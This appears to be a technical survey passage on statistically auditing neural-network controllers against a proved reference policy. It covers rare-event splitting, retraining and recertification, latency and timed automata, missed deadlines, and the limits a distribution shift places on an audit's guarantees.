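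An importance function assigns each state a number for how close it is to the event, and the levels are thresholds on this number. In the braking example, the auditor could use the margin, with smaller margins given higher importance. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses that efficiency depends strongly on the choice of thresholds. If the reference has clocks, their values matter too, because a state with a timer about to expire may be much closer to a departure than an otherwise identical state with a second left on the timer. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) presents a way to derive an importance function that accounts for timers.

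Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore states, but the auditor doesn't need to know or change any probabilities. Splitting also requires randomness after a run is copied. In the braking example, nothing random happens after that point on a dry road, so all copies of a run would end the same way.

Splitting can also give an estimate that is too low if the levels follow only one of several routes to a departure. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that their estimate is unbiased for every importance function and every number of copies, but this means only that the average over many audits is right. Suppose the true rate is 0.00001, and nine tenths of it comes from a route that the algorithm finds in one audit out of 100. Then 99 audits give an estimate of about 0.000001, a tenth of the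 true rate, and one gives about 0.0009. Repeating the audit with a different importance function may uncover the missing route, but both audits could still miss a route even if their results agree.

### Searching for departures

A search looks for departures by any available means, for instance by optimising the starting state until the network makes a mistake. A single departure, checked against the reference, proves that departures exist. If a search tries 1,000 states and finds 300 departures, however, 30% is not an estimate of the network's departure rate, because the search was choosing states to find departures. The auditor can estimate the rate from such results only if the search drew its states at random and recorded the probability of each draw, which is needed to weight the results.

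Searches for individual failures may also converge on a single kind of failure, as *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes.

#### The Beacon game

Random sampling can miss an error that decides every game between competent players. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) demonstrates this for learned world models rather than controllers. Each world model is a program, written by a language model, that reproduces a game's rules so that a planner can search ahead. A common test compares such a program with the true rules in randomly played games.

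In the game Beacon, each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. On each of their eight turns, players must choose the one action that is safe for their type or lose at once. If both survive, they reach a final round where they guess each other's type, which they can work out from the earlier moves. Two players who choose actions at random both survive with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or about 0.000015, so the probability that none of 2,000 random games reaches the final round is 0.97. The reference policy, a planner that uses the true rules, reaches it every time.

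Aguilar Martín wrote a model by hand that infers the wrong type in the final round and is correct everywhere else. It showed no errors in 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, yet a planner using it lost all 1,200 games against a planner using the correct model. When a game played by the reference policy replaced one of the random games, the test found four errors and rejected the model.

Beacon was built to make this happen, and few real tasks are so extreme, but the same arithmetic applies to any controller whose critical states come only after a long series of good decisions. An auditor who draws 1,000 of 2,000 runs from the reference policy and finds no errors can say, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of the reference's runs contain an error. If the reference is permissive, the auditor still has to add the network's own runs.

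### Retraining on the failures

Departures found by sampling or search are useful training examples. The repair loop consists of finding cases where the network fails, retraining it with these cases included, and verifying the new network.

In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues used an early version of this method on networks that predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state. A model checker or a simulator supplied the correct answers. The team searched for states that the network had wrongly classified as safe and added them to the training data. Across six systems, tuning that included this retraining lowered the highest rate of such errors from 0.33% to 0.15%. The team measured the networks' error rates on fresh samples, with Clopper-Pearson intervals.

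#### SMC-ES

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) puts statistical model checking inside the training loop for controllers. A scenario is a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.

1. Choose a small set of scenarios.
2. Train the network on this set with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the weights, simulates the changed networks, and moves the weights towards the changes that worked best.
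3. Record the lowest total reward over the set as the network's claimed performance, less a small tolerance.
4. Test the network on new random scenarios. A scenario counts as a failure if the network breaks a safety rule or falls short of the claimed reward.
5. If there are no failures, stop. Otherwise, add the failed scenarios to the set and return to step 2.

Under the certificate, at most 1% of scenarios are failures, with 99% confidence. The team tested the algorithm on simulated robots that must move forward quickly without falling. In the table, the verified figures are rewards that the network reaches in at least 99% of scenarios, while the figures for other methods are averages.

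| Robot | SMC-ES, verified | SMC-ES with sensor and motor noise, verified | Best other method, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 |

The algorithm also produced verified networks for six tasks with a speed limit, where the reward for speed conflicts with the safety rule. Of 25 publicly available networks trained by other methods, 19 failed the same safety test. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 hours of processor time, while other methods took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card.

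The certificate allows falls in up to 1% of scenarios, although the paper describes the humanoid as never falling from any initial state. The paper also uses no reference policy, but an auditor could adapt the loop by counting a departure from the reference as a failure.

#### Enlarging a verified region

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) extended the method to find how large a region a network can handle. Its algorithm, Curr-ES, starts with an ellipsoid of states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe for a linear model of the robot. It trains and verifies a network there, then stretches the ellipsoid a little along one axis and repeats the loop. If no network passes, it goes back to the last verified network and stops stretching that axis. It ends when it can't stretch any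 axis further.

The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the original for a pole balanced on a cart and 224 times for a quadrotor. The factors differ so much because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. Both correspond to stretching each axis by about 57% on average.

For each final region, the certificate again limits failures to at most 1% of scenarios, with 99% confidence and starting states drawn uniformly. The original quadrotor region makes up only 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a network could fail everywhere in it and still meet this limit. The original region therefore needs a separate test, which the Curr-ES networks also passed. Four networks trained by other methods failed in 7 to 20% of scenarios in the enlarged cart region and in 15 to 54% in the enlarged quadrotor region.

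The team also tested the networks on real machines. With a strong fan blowing at the quadrotor, the linear controller failed, while the Curr-ES networks completed the course. But networks from the first stage of training, verified only for the small region, couldn't complete the quadrotor course even in a more detailed simulator.

### Certifying the retrained network

Suppose an audit of 10,000 states finds 30 departures, and an engineer retrains the network until all 30 are gone. The count on the same 10,000 states is now zero, and the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on the departure rate. But a network that had memorised the 30 correct answers and changed nothing else would still have a departure rate of about 0.003. The formula is valid only if the samples had no influence on the network, which is no longer true after retraining.

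A theorem by Aguilar Martín gives an idea of the cost of reusing samples. For a network fixed before sampling, n clean samples give the usual upper bound, ln(1/δ)/n at confidence 1 − δ. If the samples may have influenced a network that takes ℓ bits to store, the bound becomes

((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

For a small network with 5,000 weights of 32 bits each, a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence would take about 111 million reused samples, compared with about 3,000 fresh ones. The theorem covers the worst case, and most retrained networks do more than memorise. But the bound needs so many fewer fresh samples that there is little reason to reuse old ones and rely on the network having done more than memorise them.

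The same problem limits the use of stored reference runs. An auditor can test a network on them if they weren't used to train it, but not once an engineer has retrained it on disagreements found in those runs.

Fresh samples should cover every region, not only the one the engineer repaired. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared two training sets of equal size on a simple classification task. Replacing varied ordinary examples with varied difficult ones raised accuracy in difficult regions from 45% to 77% but lowered it on ordinary cases from 92% to 71%. For their robots, the team therefore kept the original network, added a second one for risky situations, and used a learned risk score to switch between them. An auditor would have to test this combination as a whole, since an error in the risk score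 could activate the wrong network.

#### Sharing the error probability among attempts

Even with fresh samples, a bad network will eventually pass if the engineer tries often enough. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, a language model wrote programs for a game without being told one of the rules. After each correction, the test drew 120 new games, and it stopped as soon as a batch showed no errors. A single batch had a 0.046 probability of missing the rule, but with up to seven batches the probability of a wrong pass rose to 0.28. Six of 20 programs from the smaller language model passed without the rule.

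As with repeated looks at the data, the attempts share the 5%. With at most five attempts, each gets 1%, and showing a departure rate of at most 0.001 takes 4,603 clean samples per attempt instead of 2,995. If the number of attempts is not fixed in advance, attempt i can get 5%/(i(i + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The first attempt then takes 3,688 clean samples, the second 4,786 and the tenth 7,693. The calculation is still valid even though each network depends on earlier failures, because the auditor draws the new samples only after the network is fixed. Every network tested counts as an attempt, including those that the engineer later discards.

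SMC-ES allows a 1% error probability in each verification, and its proof doesn't account for repeated attempts. This probably matters little, because a network had to pass well over 1,000 scenarios in a row, while 459 would have been enough for a single attempt. A network that fails in more than 1% of scenarios has a probability of less than 0.00005 of passing 1,000 in a row, so even 200 attempts would keep the total error probability below 1%.

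## Clocks, latency and missed deadlines

A standard simulation loop pauses the plant while the network computes, so every action takes effect at the instant the state is measured. A real vehicle keeps moving during the computation. Latency is the time between measuring the state and the chosen action taking effect, and computation is only one source of it. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, also list slow motors, data transmission, tasks that wait for other tasks, and delays that engineers deliberately add for safety checks.

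### A perfect copy that brakes too late

Suppose the braking vehicle has a latency of 0.05 s, and its network agrees with the reference in every state. At 20 m/s the reference's threshold for coasting is 42 m, so the network coasts at 42.5 m. At the next decision it measures 40.5 m and commands braking. The vehicle covers another metre before the brakes engage at 39.5 m. It needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 395) ≈ 2.2 m/s.

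If runs start at 20 m/s from a random distance between 98 and 100 m, the vehicle starts braking too late in half of them. An audit against the zero-latency reference would find no departure in any of these runs.

The safety argument fails at its first premise, because an allowed action can now lead out of the safe region. If a coasting vehicle decides to go on coasting, its next chance to brake takes effect only 0.15 s later. The reference should therefore allow coasting only when

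d ≥ v²/10 + 0.15v,

which is 43 m at 20 m/s.

This threshold applies to a vehicle that is already coasting. A vehicle that is braking at the measurement keeps braking during the latency and would then coast for only 0.1 s, so 41.98 m is enough. The right decision depends on the command in progress as well as on distance and speed, so the auditor has to add that command to the state to keep the reference memoryless. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, do the same for linear control systems with a delay by adding the previous input to the state.

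The auditor has to include latency in both the simulated loop and the reference. If latency is only in the loop, a run can end in a collision without any departure from the reference, so the departure rate is no longer an upper bound on the failure rate. If latency is only in the reference, the simulated vehicle brakes sooner than the real one and passes through different states, so the departure rate is measured over the wrong distribution.

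Xu and colleagues point out that deeper networks are generally more accurate but need more computation. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 1.2 m further during an extra 60 ms of latency, which has the same effect as misplacing the braking line by 1.2 m. An auditor who compares two networks should therefore simulate each with its own latency.

### The control loop as a timed automaton

A timed automaton has a finite set of locations, edges that join them, and clocks. The clocks are real-valued variables that all advance at the same rate. A guard is a condition on the clocks that must hold when the system takes an edge, and taking an edge can also reset some clocks to zero. An invariant is a condition that must hold while the system stays in a location.

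The following automaton describes a control loop with a latency between 20 and 50 ms. Clock x measures the milliseconds since the last measurement, and clock y measures the milliseconds since the last action took effect.

| Location | Invariant | Edge | Guard | Clock reset | Next location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | x ≤ 50 | apply the action | x ≥ 20 | y | Wait |
| Wait | x ≤ 100 | measure the state | x ≥ 100 | x | Compute |

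In Compute, the guard rules out any action before 20 ms, and the invariant forces the system to leave by 50 ms. In Wait, the guard and invariant together allow the system to leave only at x = 100. A state of the automaton is a location with a value for each clock, such as Compute with x = 30 and y = 95.

The automaton allows an action to take effect at any time from 20 to 50 ms after the vehicle decides on it. Even if the vehicle decides exactly every 100 ms, the time an action stays in force can therefore vary. If one action takes effect after 20 ms and the next after 50 ms, the first stays in force for 130 ms. If the delays are reversed, it lasts only 70 ms.

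### The right action at the wrong moment

A reference policy with clocks specifies both an action and when to take it. Larsen and Zimmermann illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries a box past a drill and a paint station to a piston. The box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each stage, and the controller must kick it off the belt while it is at the piston. In each state, the reference policy prescribes either an action or waiting. A network can deviate by kicking the box too early, at the paint station, or by missing the deadline and letting it pass the piston.

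If the kick takes effect only after a delay, the controller has to order it in advance. A box that has just arrived at the drill reaches the piston after 16 to 20 seconds and leaves it after 24 to 30, so it is certain to be there between 20 and 24 seconds. With a delay of 22 seconds, a kick ordered when the box arrives at the drill always works. If each stage could take 6 to 10 seconds, the box might reach the piston as late as 20 seconds or leave as early as 18, so no strategy would be certain to succeed. The auditor would then have no proved reference to compare a network with.

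The auditor can catch both kinds of timing error by running another automaton, a monitor, alongside the network. The monitor moves to a location called Departed if the network acts while the reference requires waiting, or if the network has not acted by the time the reference stops allowing it to wait. *UPPAAL-SMC* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2012) describes a query language in which `Pr[<=20000](<> Monitor.Departed)` estimates the probability of a departure within 20,000 ms.

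Networks that decide at fixed intervals are especially prone to acting late. Suppose the reference requires an action within a 60 ms window, and the network decides every 100 ms. If the window opens at a random point in the cycle, there is a 40% chance that no decision falls inside it. The network then deviates from the reference, even if it would have chosen the right action at every moment in the window.

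### Clock zones as regions for sampling

A zone is a set of clock values defined by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them. In the Wait location above, for instance, the clocks always satisfy x ≤ 100, y ≥ 0 and 20 ≤ x − y ≤ 50. Larsen and Zimmermann write the conveyor strategy as one instruction per zone.

Zones make good audit regions because the reference's instruction changes only at their edges. A network that always acts 5 ms too early is wrong only in a 5 ms strip before the zone where the action becomes legal. That strip should get its own share of the samples, like the strip along the braking line.

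The clocks in a zone depend on each other, which complicates drawing values from it. One method draws each clock from its full range and rejects combinations outside the zone. For the Wait zone, with x between 20 and 100 and y between 0 and 80, about 30% of draws fall inside the zone. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Approximation of Optimal Schedulers for Probabilistic Timed Automata*, found that the time this method takes grows exponentially with the number of clocks. Their faster method draws one clock at a time, in random order, from the values that the earlier draws leave possible. It does not guarantee a uniform sample. This did not affect their search for extreme cases, but an auditor estimating a departure rate would have to correct for it with weights.

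### How UPPAAL SMC draws delays

If an automaton leaves its timing open, its departure probability is undefined until a rule determines the delays. UPPAAL SMC draws them at random, using a rule introduced in *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2011). The distribution is uniform between the earliest and latest possible moments if an invariant limits the delay, and otherwise exponential with a rate that the modeller sets. When a model has several components, each draws its own delay, and the one with the shortest delay acts first.

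David and colleagues use a game to show what this adds to a worst-case analysis. Two players share one hammer, and each has to drive in three nails. Each player can finish in 59 seconds at best and 150 at worst, but one of them wins 59% of the games when delays are uniformly distributed. That percentage depends on the uniform distribution, which is assumed rather than measured from the players.

The same assumption matters in the braking example, where a vehicle that orders braking at 40.5 m while travelling at 20 m/s starts too late if the latency exceeds 25 ms.

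| Latency | Probability of braking too late |
|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 10 ms | 8% |
| Uniform, 0 to 50 ms | 50% |
| Uniform, 0 to 100 ms | 75% |
| Uniform, 20 to 50 ms | 83% |
| Any delay from 0 to 50 ms, with no stated distribution | anywhere from 0 to 100% |

Suppose an engineer knows that the latency is usually about 10 ms but sets a limit of 100 ms in the model to be safe. In a proof, a generous limit only makes the result more cautious. In UPPAAL SMC, the same limit makes long delays common and raises the estimated probability of braking too late to 75%. Where early actions are dangerous, as at the paint station, a generous limit makes the system look safer than it is.

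The tool also accepts user-defined distributions, so an auditor can measure latency on the real hardware, put the measured distribution into the model, and report it as part of the sampling distribution.

### When the environment may choose any delay

An auditor who has no good reason to assume a distribution for the delays can leave them unspecified. A probabilistic timed automaton allows this because it combines clocks and random events with unspecified choices. A scheduler is a rule that settles all of these choices, including the delays. Each scheduler gives one probability of a departure, so the automaton has a smallest and a largest probability across schedulers.

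D'Argenio and colleagues search for these extremes by sampling schedulers, each identified by a single integer. At each choice, the program hashes the integer with the current state and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which picks an option. The same scheduler therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, and the program doesn't need to store a table of choices. The program simulates many runs under each scheduler, concentrates on the most promising schedulers, and reports the highest and lowest probabilities it finds.

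In tests of the method on two communication protocols, UPPAAL SMC's single estimate could lie anywhere between the minimum and maximum probabilities. For a protocol in which two senders share a cable, the estimate was close to the minimum for deadlines below about 1.9 ms and close to the maximum above that. With three senders, the exhaustive model checker PRISM ran out of memory, but the sampled schedulers gave probabilities from 0.246 to 0.640 that all three messages would get through within 4 ms.

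A search would practically never find the late braking if its schedulers chose between acting and waiting at each millisecond. Suppose a latency can be any whole number of milliseconds from 0 to 50. To exceed 25 ms, a scheduler has to choose to wait 26 times in a row, which only about one random scheduler in 67 million does. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid this problem by using zones. Their program first picks an edge and then a moment from the whole period in which the edge is available, so about half the schedulers would exceed 25 ms.

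By sampling schedulers, an auditor can show that a network departs from the reference policy too often, but not that it stays within the limit under every scheduler. If one scheduler makes the network depart in 5% of runs, the worst case is at least 5%, apart from statistical error. If 10,000 schedulers all give less than 0.1%, a worse one may still exist. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)*, explain that no finite sample can rule this out without further knowledge of the model. They also divide the allowed error probability among all the schedulers they test, as an auditor must do for regions or repeated attempts.

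In the braking example, simulating only the longest latency instead of running the search would miss the worst case. A braking vehicle that switches to coasting 20 ms after one measurement and back to braking 50 ms after the next coasts for 130 ms. If the latency were 50 ms both times, it would coast for only 100 ms. The safe threshold for a braking vehicle at 20 m/s is therefore 42.59 m with a variable latency and 41.98 m with a constant one.

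#### Treating all timings alike

Barbot, Basset and colleagues, in *Uniform Sampling for Timed Automata with Application to Language Inclusion Measurement*, sample runs with a fixed number of steps so that every possible timing has the same probability density. Suppose two processing stages together may take up to 100 ms. A step-by-step simulator draws the first delay uniformly from 0 to 100 ms and the second from the time that remains, so the first stage takes more than 50 ms in half the runs. If all pairs of delays are equally likely, this happens in only a quarter of the runs, because a long first delay leaves fewer possibilities for the second.

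Barbot and colleagues split the automaton into zones to calculate how much room each choice leaves for later ones, then draw the next step in proportion to that room. The method requires an upper limit on every delay. An auditor could use it to estimate what share of all timing patterns leads to a departure. This share can help compare networks when the latency is unknown, but it does not predict how often departures will occur in use.

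Another option is to prove safety under delay without sampling, and *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method for doing this for neural controllers of systems with a time delay and uncertain parameters. No guarantee can hold for every delay in the case of the braking vehicle, because a coasting vehicle reaches the obstacle from any distance if the brake command is delayed long enough.

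### Worst-case execution time, jitter and missed deadlines

Three measurements of timing are easy to confuse. The worst-case execution time is the longest a piece of code can take to run on given hardware. Jitter is the variation in latency from one decision to the next. A missed deadline is a decision that isn't ready when the system needs it. A controller can have a long execution time with no jitter, or a lot of jitter without missing a deadline.

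A published average latency provides little information about late decisions. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 timed network evaluations on a small microcontroller. Even if an auditor had all 1,000 times and none exceeded the limit, the auditor could conclude only that at most 0.3% of evaluations exceed it, with 95% confidence and assuming the evaluations are independent. At ten decisions per second, a 0.3% rate would still mean one late decision about every 33 seconds.

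A limit on execution time is hard to prove. Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing of Controller Implementations Under Timing Uncertainties*, report a consensus that safe limits for modern hardware are excessively pessimistic, and that learned components make this worse because their processing time can depend on sensor input. Xu and colleagues add that execution times often have a long tail, so a system designed around the worst case reserves time it almost never uses.

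Engineers can limit the pattern of missed deadlines, for example to at most three in a row. They then have to decide what command the system sends after a miss and what happens to the late computation. Hold repeats the last command, and Zero sends an input of zero. Kill stops the late computation, while Skip-Next lets it finish and skips the next one.

In the braking example, an input of zero means no acceleration, so under Zero a missed deadline releases the brakes. For a vehicle at 20 m/s with less than 2 m to spare, a single miss is enough to cause a collision. Hold keeps the brakes on, but if the vehicle is coasting, both rules let it coast further.

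Some systems remove jitter by applying every action at the start of the next period, even if it is ready earlier. The latency is then always 0.1 s, and the coasting threshold at 20 m/s rises to 44 m. If the system can also miss three deadlines in a row, the vehicle can coast for another 0.3 s, and the threshold becomes 50 m. An actuator that brakes whenever no command arrives in time would keep the threshold at 44 m.

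#### Measuring deviation from ideal timing

Ghosh and colleagues tested how far missed deadlines push a system away from its ideal path, the one it follows when it meets every deadline. Over 150 decisions, each either on time or late, the number of possible patterns is far too large to check one by one. They therefore sampled patterns at random, in four steps:

1. Simulate 50 random patterns and take the largest deviation, plus a small margin, as a first guess at a bound.
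2. Simulate 1,288 new random patterns.
3. If all of them stay within the bound, accept it.
4. Otherwise, raise the bound to just above the deviation that broke it, and return to step 2.

The number 1,288 comes from a Bayes factor test with a uniform prior. The test is strict here because it requires a factor of 415,000. If 1% of patterns exceeded the bound, the chance of 1,288 patterns all staying within it would be about 2.4 in a million, so many rounds of raising the bound add little risk.

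The controllers were simple linear ones. The table gives the average bound over 50 repetitions of the procedure.

| System | Misses allowed in a row | Hold and Kill | Zero and Kill | Hold and Skip-Next | Zero and Skip-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuit | 3 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Electric steering | 3 | 3.81 | 7.84 | 4.65 | 7.21 |
| Unstable system | 1 | 3.55 | 11.12 | 7.07 | 9.78 |
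| Model car | 3 | 8.76 | 15.93 | 14.20 | 14.02 |

The best rule for handling missed deadlines depends on the system. Hold and Kill gave the smallest deviation in three systems, but Zero and Skip-Next did best for the circuit. An auditor therefore has to simulate the rule that the real system uses.

For electric steering under Hold and Kill, a deterministic method that covers every pattern gave a bound of 12.37, more than three times the bound from Ghosh and colleagues. For the unstable system, it found no bound within an hour. Ghosh and colleagues describe theirs as a bound on the maximum deviation, but their test supports it for only 99% of random patterns. They drew all permitted patterns with equal probability. When up to three misses in a row are allowed, patterns drawn this way miss about 43% of deadlines, far more than a working system should, but they almost never include the most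 extreme pattern, which repeats three misses and a hit throughout.

One result for the model car suggests an error. The deterministic method gave a bound of 6.01 under Hold and Kill, below the statistical bound of 8.76. The statistical bound is only slightly larger than a deviation that occurred in a simulation, so a correct bound on all patterns of missed deadlines can't be that much lower.

In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under Timing Uncertainties*, Ghosh and colleagues extended the method to systems with an uncertain starting state and disturbances at every step. The number of samples needed still depends only on the strength of the guarantee, not on the length of the run. An auditor can sample missed deadlines the same way for a neural controller, but count the runs that contain a departure instead of measuring distance.

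### Running a network inside a timed model

To audit timing and decisions together, the auditor needs a simulator that has clocks and can run the network. *Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop Systems with UPPAAL SMC* (Bernardeschi, Cococcioni and Pagani, 2026) connects UPPAAL to Python so that timed automata with random delays can call a PyTorch network. The auditor could add a monitor for the reference policy to such a model and directly estimate the probability that the controller departs from that policy.

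Taking an edge in a timed automaton uses no model time, however long the computer takes to evaluate the network, so the modeller has to represent the network's latency explicitly, for instance with a location like Compute.

#### Switching controllers when time runs out

A system can also limit the effect of latency by handing control to a simpler controller. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) model such a switch as a timed automaton in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*. The switch starts a clock and waits for the next observation. If the observation arrives before the clock reaches a threshold t, the switch calls the learned network. Otherwise, it calls an alternative controller, such as hand-written driving rules, which keeps control until a stated condition holds, for example that the road is clear.

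The designer has to choose the threshold and the alternative controller. To compare the options, Su and colleagues convert the automaton into a Markov decision process and replace each condition on the clock with the probability that it holds. They take these probabilities from an assumed distribution of delays or from frequencies in simulation. Their tool, MOPMC, then looks for the choice that best balances goals such as comfort and efficiency while keeping other quantities, such as the probability of leaving the lane, within fixed limits.

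The tool enforces these limits, which Su and colleagues call hard constraints, only in the converted model. If long delays are more common on the road than in the simulation, the real system may exceed a limit that the model satisfies. An auditor should therefore simulate the chosen switch again with measured delays.

A switch that brakes the vehicle whenever the network's command has not arrived within 50 ms of the measurement could also make the braking reference easier to apply. The time from measurement to action would never exceed 50 ms, even if nobody can prove a limit on the network's execution time. The proof would need a time limit only for the switch and the brakes, which are much simpler. A longer threshold would cause fewer unnecessary stops, but at 20 m/s every extra 10 ms adds 0.2 m to the distance at which a coasting vehicle has to brake.

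The audit should then treat the network and the switch as one controller and check the commands that reach the brakes. A coast command that arrives too late never takes effect, so it does not count as a departure. The automatic braking that replaces it does not count either if the reference is permissive.

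## What a passed audit does and does not establish

Suppose an auditor simulates 2,995 independent runs of the braking network, with latency included in both the simulation and the reference, and finds no departure. Written out in full, the result is:

Passing the audit establishes, with 95% confidence, that this fixed network has at most a 0.001 probability of departing from this reference policy during a run drawn from this distribution and simulated in this model.

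If the proof holds in the model and every run starts in the safe region, the probability of a collision is also at most 0.001, because a run without departures stays safe.

The claim is about the average run. If runs start at random between 98 and 100 m, a network that crashes from every point in one 2 mm stretch still satisfies it. The claim is also per run, so a vehicle that approaches 50 obstacles a day could crash every 20 days on average without contradicting it.

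### Five premises and how each can fail

The claim depends on independent samples, an unchanged network, a representative distribution, a faithful model and a valid reference proof. Any of these conditions can fail even when the audit shows no departures.

Suppose 100 processors each simulate 30 runs, but all start from the same random seed. The 3,000 runs are 100 copies of the same 30, so the samples are not independent. Thirty clean runs support an upper bound of only 9.5%.

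Suppose the audited network matches the reference perfectly, and an engineer later rounds its distance input to the nearest half metre to save memory. At 41.8 m and 20 m/s, the network receives 42 m and coasts. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle is 39.8 m from the obstacle but needs 40 m to stop. The audit result was correct for the original network, but it does not cover the modified one.

An unrepresentative distribution can hide failures. The highway network of Prebet and colleagues crashed in almost every run once the other cars braked more often. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends checking whether a distribution arises naturally from the problem or the analyst constructed it. A uniform distribution over distances and speeds is constructed, so a bound computed under it does not limit how often a vehicle will encounter a departure.

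As an example of an unfaithful model, suppose the real distance sensor reads 1 m too far and the simulated one is exact. When the vehicle is 41.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, the network receives a reading of 42.5 m and coasts, as the reference would given the same reading. The vehicle then has 39.5 m left and hits the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s, even if it brakes fully from there.

The reference proof can also be valid for a different system from the one being audited. The train rule v² < 2B(e − p) is safe for a controller that can react at any moment. If an auditor uses it for a vehicle that decides every 0.1 s, the rule allows coasting at 41 m and 20 m/s. A network that starts at 99 m and 20 m/s and never departs from this rule coasts down to 39 m, where it is too late to stop, and crashes at about 3.2 m/s.

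Some of these failures are easy to detect. A cryptographic hash of the weights and the surrounding code shows whether the installed controller is the audited one. Replaying recorded drives in the simulator can reveal a sensor error. The distribution is harder to check because it describes what the vehicle will meet in the future.

### When conditions change after the audit

Let D be the distribution of runs in the audit and D′ the distribution in use. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

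TV(D, D′) = max over events A of |D(A) − D′(A)|.

If A is the event that a run contains a departure, then

D′(A) ≤ D(A) + TV(D, D′).

With an audited bound of 0.001 and a distance of 0.05, the departure rate in use is at most 0.051. The actual rate can come close to this limit. Suppose 5% of runs on a new route are on gravel, which the audit never included, and the network departs in all of them. If the other runs are like those in the audit, the overall rate can reach 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.05095.

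More sampling would hardly lower the bound in use. Ten times as many clean runs would reduce the audited bound to 0.0001, but the bound in use would fall only from 0.051 to 0.0501.

A better bound is available if the audit included the conditions that become more common. Suppose 1% of audited runs were on ice, 6% of runs in use are on ice, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is again 0.05, but no run is more than six times as likely in use as in the audit, so the departure rate in use is at most 6 × 0.001 = 0.006.

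Regional results help in the same way. In the three-region example, the departure rates were 0.001 on the open road, 0.02 on the approach and 0.2 at the boundary, which gave an overall rate of 0.0047. If 5% of the weight moves from the open road to the boundary, the new overall rate is

0.85 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.0147.

The total variation bound would give 0.0547. The lower figure assumes that the distribution within each region stays the same.

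Small changes can also build up over a run. If the disturbance distribution at each step changes by 0.001, the distribution of whole runs can change by up to 0.18 over 200 independent steps.

#### Guarantees for a family of distributions

Another approach is to prove a result for many distributions at once. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, do this for systems that they can simulate but not analyse. They give each run a performance score and look for a threshold that the score reaches with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, where the user chooses λ. The guarantee covers every distribution of starting states of the form

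(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is a mixture of uniform distributions over the regions they explored, Q is any distribution at all, and α is the share that Q may contribute.

The method trains several networks to predict the score from the starting state. The highest and lowest predictions form a band, which is wide where the networks disagree. Sherlock, a verification tool, finds the widest point, and the method simulates new runs from around it and retrains the networks with the new results. At the end, Sherlock computes the lowest prediction anywhere in the explored regions. The threshold is that prediction minus a margin for prediction error.

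Dutta and colleagues tested this on ten simulated systems with neural controllers and found it more robust to changes in the distribution than conformal prediction, a standard way of statistically bounding prediction errors. The method is less suited to rare departures. The margin is proportional to λ, so raising the guarantee from 95% to 99.9% makes the margin 50 times as large if its other term stays the same. The method also needs a score that varies smoothly enough to predict, such as the smallest braking margin in a run, but a departure is a yes-or-no result.

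For a departure rate alone, allowing an arbitrary Q brings back the earlier problem. If the rate under P is at most 0.001 and α is 0.05, the rate under the mixture can reach 0.05095.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) addresses a different gap, where the auditor knows roughly how each input varies but not how the inputs depend on each other. Suppose 10% of encounters happen above 18 m/s and 10% begin closer than 45 m. If speed and distance are independent, both conditions hold in 1% of encounters, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The paper's method carries such ranges through a feed-forward network and gives lower and upper bounds on a safety probability that hold for every input distribution consistent with what the auditor knows.

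#### Auditing again in each operating window

An auditor can keep drawing new samples instead of predicting how conditions will change. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this approach to power grids. Grid operators want to know whether losing any single line would overload another. Calculating this exactly for every line takes too long, so they use a quick approximation to decide which cases to skip.

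In each operating window, Manoharan's method works as follows:

1. The approximation gives every possible outage a danger score.
2. The method draws a random sample of outages and calculates their effects exactly.
3. It tests possible cut-off scores in order, strictest first, with a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of overloads below each cut-off. It stops at the first cut-off that fails and uses the last one that passed.
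4. It calculates every outage above the cut-off exactly and skips the unsampled ones below it.

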